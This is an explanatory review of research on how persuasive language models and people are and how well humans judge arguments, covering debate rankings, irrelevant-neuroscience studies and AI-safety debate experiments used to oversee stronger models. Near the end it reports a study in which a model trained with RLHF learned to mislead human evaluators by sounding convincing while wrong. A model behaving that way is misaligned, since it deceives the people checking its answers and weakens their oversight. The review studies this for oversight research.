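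The researchers ran each model in three ways. In the simplest, the model wrote its replies directly. In the second, some copies of the model drafted possible sentences, another picked the most persuasive ones, and another removed repetition. The third also retrieved examples from a collection of political arguments.

To measure how persuasive the debaters sounded, the researchers recruited 3,234 people in the UK. Each compared three pairs of excerpts and chose the one in which a given speaker argued more persuasively. Each excerpt was four turns long, and the two speakers always argued from the same side of politics. Seven people judged each pair, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the debaters from the resulting 9,702 judgements. Individual judgements were noisy, with an alpha of 0.188. All nine model versions ranked above all 13 students.

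The second ranking used the debate results. PERSUASIO follows a system the argumentation researcher Henry Prakken described in 2006, in which every sentence counts as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, asking a neutral question, conceding a point or withdrawing one. The first speaker makes a claim and the second opposes it. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the debate is a draw and each side gets half a win.

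Suppose one debater claims that residential streets should have a 20 mph limit and the other claims they should not. The second debater can admit that injuries fell in the next town without losing the debate. He loses only if he accepts the limit or gives up his own claim.

A student came first in this ranking, and students took five of the top ten places (the paper's text gives six, but its table shows five). The crowd's two favourite models fell to 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models sound more persuasive than they are logical.

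The published ranks support a weaker conclusion. Even under the formal rules, the models had an average rank of 8.0 and the students 13.9, and students took the bottom eight places. The model ranked higher in 90 of the 117 possible pairings of a model with a student. But the formal ranking doesn't reproduce the crowd's order within each group. The two rankings disagree on 39 of the 78 pairings of students, as they would by chance, and on 22 of the 36 pairings of models.

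### What the formal ranking measures

Robinson and colleagues call the second ranking "logical persuasiveness", but the rules don't require anyone to check whether a claim is true or a conclusion follows. A debater who ignores every good point and never gives in can't do worse than draw. The ranking mostly measures who gives in, which also depends on temperament and instructions. The models' prompts explained how to win, and the second and third versions' instructions for choosing sentences ranked conceding and withdrawing as the least persuasive moves.

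The models also judged whether they themselves had conceded. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others, and that a neutral judge might have produced a different ranking. GPT-4o interpreted what the students wrote, so a student could lose the debate if it misclassified a polite remark as a concession.

Chance may also explain some of the gap between the rankings. Judging by the totals, each student took part in fewer than five debates on average, compared with 36 for each version of a model. With so few debates each, some students would probably rank near the top and others near the bottom even if they were equally good. The researchers report no confidence intervals. They also warn that the second-placed entry, the simplest version of Mistral, never debated a person.

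In a fairer test of logic, specialists in argument would read complete debates without knowing who took part, and mark unsupported claims and unanswered objections. Subject experts could check the facts separately. Compared with such a test, PERSUASIO provides weak evidence that these models' arguments are illogical, though it provides good evidence that people find them persuasive.

### What retrieval added

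Adding retrieval might look like a way to test the effect of facts. The table shows how the models' ranks out of 22 changed.

| Model | Crowd rank: simple | Crowd rank: several copies | Crowd rank: with retrieval | Formal rank: simple | Formal rank: several copies | Formal rank: with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 14 |
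| Mistral Medium | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Adding retrieval to the version that used several copies of a model improved every model's standing with the crowd. Under the formal rules, GPT-4o and Grok 3 ranked lower with retrieval, while Mistral ranked higher. Robinson and colleagues suggest that features such as fluency, structure and dense evidence impress readers without improving the reasoning.

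The system retrieved examples of how people on the left or right argued in 2020 and 2021, and of how they attacked or supported particular claims. It used some of these to give the model a political persona with values, favourite sources and a style of speaking. The model could have become more persuasive by using facts from the examples, but it could equally have done so by sounding more like a committed politician. Nobody counted the factual claims in the excerpts, so the comparison doesn't show whether readers were responding to evidence.

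### Irrelevant neuroscience

The experiments that come closest to varying factual content for both lay people and experts use explanations rather than arguments. In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also included a fact about the brain that added nothing to the explanation.

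One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The added sentence attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. A fact-checker could check that claim, but it doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

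The study had 81 novices, 22 students taking a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups were more satisfied with good explanations than with bad ones. The brain facts made explanations more satisfying to novices and students, especially bad explanations. Experts were no more satisfied with bad explanations that included brain facts, and were less satisfied with good explanations that included them.

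Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of education. Each person rated up to four explanations from −3 to 3. The effect of the irrelevant brain facts on ratings again depended on expertise. The table shows odds ratios derived from the fitted model. Values above 1 mean that adding the brain fact raised the odds of a higher rating.

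| Level of education | People | Odds ratio for adding an irrelevant brain fact |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

In the same model, the odds were 2.0 times as high for a good explanation as for a bad one. For people without a university degree, adding an irrelevant fact therefore raised the odds at least as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. These values are approximate because the model assumes that each step in education has the same effect.

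The gap between ratings of good and bad explanations wasn't significantly larger among experts than among non-experts, and some experts gave high ratings to explanations that only repeated the finding. On average, good explanations scored 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Experts distinguished the two more sharply in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66.

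The effect doesn't appear with every text and audience either. Väth and colleagues also had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate the explanations of the finding about other people's knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the brain fact, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. These students had some scientific training and rated explanations of only one finding. In the online study, ratings varied between findings about as much as between good and bad explanations.

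Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found that lay people slightly favoured explanations that included neuroscience. The effect was larger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they rated how convincing a text was or gave a verdict as jurors. Irrelevant facts may therefore improve readers' impressions of a text more than they persuade.

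The added facts also make an explanation longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two influences in a study of 322 people. Length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. The cause of the difference between lay people and experts is less clear, since researchers cannot randomly assign expertise. Neuroscientists may recognise that the added fact is irrelevant, or people with more education may simply read such texts more critically. The table gives some support to the second possibility, because the benefit had almost disappeared among people with any natural science degree.

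Of these comparisons, only the neuroscience experiments varied factual content directly, and they varied only irrelevant facts. They show that lay people sometimes give credit for information that a specialist would ignore or dislike, but not that specialists care less about relevant evidence. A road-safety researcher might value the injury figures for a 20 mph limit more than a lay reader would, because she knows how rare good before-and-after data are.

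No study appears to have asked experts and lay people to judge the same arguments with different amounts of relevant factual content. Researchers could write each argument in three versions: with no figures, with several relevant figures, and with the same number of irrelevant figures. Asking specialists in the subject, specialists in argument and lay people to rate all three versions would show whether the groups disagree about facts in general or only about which facts matter.

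### People who persuade for a living

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict the effects of campaign messages, and compared the predictions with experimental results. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than the public, even though campaign consultants have a practical reason to know which messages work.

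Lay raters, like campaign professionals, are poor at picking the more persuasive of two messages, so if the two disagree about whether an argument needs more facts, there is no strong reason to trust the professional more. Professionals may get little useful feedback, because they usually learn whether their campaign won but rarely what would have happened with a different leaflet.

Persuading someone is a different skill from predicting what will persuade the public. In direct conversation, elite debaters changed attitudes more than randomly chosen laypeople did, perhaps because they could hear objections and respond to them. Professionals seem to have less of an advantage over AI in writing. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment that compared political messages by GPT-4 with messages by professional consultants. Both sets changed minds to a similar degree, though GPT-4 often did better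 when the message leaned right.

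## Judging arguments when the correct answer is known

Most persuasion experiments can't show whether people were right to change their minds, because they use questions with no agreed answer. Some researchers use questions whose answers they know, so they can mark each judgement as right or wrong. In these experiments, quotations from the evidence make people more accurate, and arguments built around the quotations seem to add little further accuracy. In some studies, people are also more accurate when they hear two opposing sides rather than one. People who hear only one side can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

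Much of this work comes from research on AI safety. When a model outperforms the person checking it, that person can't easily tell whether its answers are right. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for different answers while a person decides between them. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

### Debates about an unread story

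Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Experienced writers read the story and argued for one answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three supporting quotations. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

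The judges were 194 online workers who hadn't read the story and had 90 seconds to search it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the story. The table shows how often they were right, broken down by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
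|---|---|---|---|
| People short of time often chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read the story called it the best wrong answer | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly in every row of the results table, though the researchers conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a later survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

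Judges favoured the answer with more support, even though they earned most of their pay for being right. Each extra quotation raised the share of judges who chose an answer by 4.2 percentage points, and each extra ten words of argument raised it by 1.2 points. Judges had some reason to favour answers with more quotations if writers could find more of them for correct answers, but otherwise they were giving credit for quantity.

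The writers had argued for their own answers without responding to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added rebuttals and gave 16 of their best judges up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise abstained. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference wasn't significant, and with so few judges the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

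### Adding an opponent

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection but hid them completely from the judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, defended different answers over three rounds. In each round, both copies wrote up to 150 words at the same time, after reading each other's arguments from any earlier rounds. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

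For comparison, judges also read or took part in conversations with a single adviser. The adviser defended one of the two answers, chosen at random, so judges couldn't assume that answer was right. The adviser could write twice as much per round as each debater, which kept the total length similar.

The 21 human judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after hearing one adviser. Judges who saw only a question and its two possible answers were right 60% of the time, although they answered a different set of 24 questions.

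These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Khan and colleagues' 60% baseline comes from judges with no information about the story, so the quotations alone could account for much of the 28-point gain. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the quotations, a comparison Khan and colleagues didn't run with human judges.

The 10-point advantage over a single adviser is better evidence that an opponent helps, because both conditions included arguments and verified quotations. Khan and colleagues read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 74% of the errors with one adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from it. In debates, the most common problem was poor quotations chosen by the debater with the correct answer, which contributed to 67% of the errors.

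An opponent can also counter paltering (misleading people with true statements), which checking a quotation won't reveal. Suppose a campaigner accurately quotes a council report's injury figures for one street. A reader who asks what else the report contains may get an evasive reply, but an opponent who has read it can quote the total for the town, though only if they find the right passage.

### What verification adds

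Khan and colleagues tested the quotations separately, but only with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The model was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, so the arguments around them mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer.

Human judges may respond similarly. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations, and adding arguments to quotations had no detectable effect in either study by Parrish and colleagues. But no study in this group compared how human judges respond to verified and unverified quotations. An exact match shows only that the quoted words appear in the source, not that they support the answer.

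### Why persuasive debaters can help

More persuasive debaters can make judges more or less accurate, depending on which side benefits more. Suppose the debater with the correct answer has a Bradley–Terry score of 3 and the other has a score of 2, so the judge is right 60% of the time. If better arguments raise the scores to 9 and 3, accuracy rises to 75%, even though the wrong side has also become more persuasive.

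With a single adviser who is wrong half the time, accuracy is

accuracy = (share convinced by a correct adviser + share unconvinced by a wrong one) / 2

Suppose a correct adviser convinces 80% of judges and a wrong one convinces 40%, so 60% reject the wrong advice. If judges see each adviser equally often, their accuracy is (80 + 60) / 2 = 70%. If better rhetoric raises the shares convinced to 90% and 60%, accuracy falls to 65% because the wrong adviser gains more.

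Khan and colleagues found both patterns with model judges. They had models write several versions of each argument and had another model, which couldn't see the story, pick the most persuasive one. The judges reached more correct verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when a single adviser was more persuasive.

There is less evidence from human judges. In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as debaters, and human judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters (86% to 92%). The questions differed, and the weaker models also used more quotations that didn't match the story, so better evidence could explain the result just as well as better rhetoric. Human accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker models, although model judges had found one much more persuasive than the other.

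### Judges with prior beliefs

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited human judges with differing beliefs about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have prior opinions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers compared debates with single advisers on 121 difficult claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. They also tested claims about climate change, but with language models as judges.

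Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that debate improved human judges' accuracy more than it had in the COVID-19 study, although their judges were less accurate to begin with.

Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance whether humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued on one side that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and on the other that it had only funded research and then given up. The debaters didn't provide verified quotations, and the researchers told participants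 not to look anything up.

The table includes the first verdicts of two further groups, which are comparable because both groups gave these verdicts after reading a debate but before discussing it. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

| What people heard | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51% | 49% | 41% | 44% |
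| Debate only | 92 | 41% | 58% | 35% | 11% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 34% | 11% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The single adviser moved people away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In the debate-only group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Adding small-group discussion to the debate made little difference to accuracy, with 63% of people right just before the discussion and 62% after it.

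Carro and colleagues emphasise the debate-only group, whose accuracy improved by 16 points. Across all three groups that read a debate, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of about 10 points. An accuracy of 59% is better than guessing, but far below the 88% in the story debates. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have subject experts check them.

When the same three groups are combined, accuracy on the specific question rose from 65% to 70% among people whose prior general belief was correct. Among those whose general belief was wrong, it rose from 28% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong answer.

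The second group gained more mainly because more of its members started with a wrong specific answer. Debate corrected 33% of the people with a wrong answer whose general belief was also wrong, and 38% of those whose general belief was correct. General belief seems to have mattered more for people who started with the right specific answer. Of those whose general belief was wrong, 28% abandoned the right answer, compared with 12% of those whose general belief was correct, though the 28% is based on only 40 people.

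### Accurate facts and a wrong conclusion

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which neither side was allowed to invent facts. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the original story, and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

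In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgement. The researchers assigned this style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side. The style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it. Before recruiting participants, the researchers kept only debates in which the style changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect.

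Presentation can influence the verdict even when the argument faces an opponent and the facts are accurate. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using the presentation style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them resist it, but people who already doubted that side may also have looked harder for faults.

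People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in every debate, so the gap may instead reflect easier stories among the two in which the correct side spoke first. Khan and colleagues found little effect of position on human judges in the story debates.

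Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Telling people to concentrate on such evidence might help, but the researchers didn't test that. In some of the stories, the physical evidence may simply have pointed more clearly to the culprit.

### One voice and no opponent

People usually judge a model's answer without hearing from an opponent, and can then mistake a confident tone for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertively models worded their answers. People preferred the more assertive versions, and the wording distorted their judgements of the errors. They also gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preference scores. A reader might trust "injuries fell by 30%" more than "injuries probably fell by about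 30%", even if the second summarises uncertain data more faithfully.

These errors can also affect how a model learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, or that a program predicts they will. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) concluded that a model trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

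The researchers then trained a model using the true answers as the reward instead, and had people evaluate its work on 160 questions. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. People's tendency to approve wrong answers increased much less than under the usual training. On factual questions, the model had learned to give correct answers but not to explain them well, and its unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to say they were unsure. On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness more closely.

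Approval can therefore be a misleading measure of accuracy. It may rise because answers only sound better, while a more accurate model may gain little approval if its explanations are poor. Persuasiveness ratings have the same problem, but when the correct answer is known, researchers can count how often people approve a wrong one.

### Time and practice

Human judges may also need time to examine the evidence, but researchers have barely varied how much time they get. In a pilot for their first study, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and found almost no difference in accuracy when judges had the arguments. That range is too narrow to show what an unhurried reader could do. The follow-up allowed five minutes but also used different judges, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of extra time.

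Khan and colleagues' judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each, and had weeks of practice. Most judges in the 2026 studies were new to the task and read only one debate. Time and practice may explain part of the difference in accuracy, as may the verified quotations and easier questions. An experiment could separate these influences by giving new and experienced judges the same debates, with and without verified quotations, and with and without a time limit.

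Interacting with the debaters doesn't seem to help judges. In a study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could comment and ask questions between rounds were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript.

Extra judges may be more useful. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy after debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Some of that gain may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.
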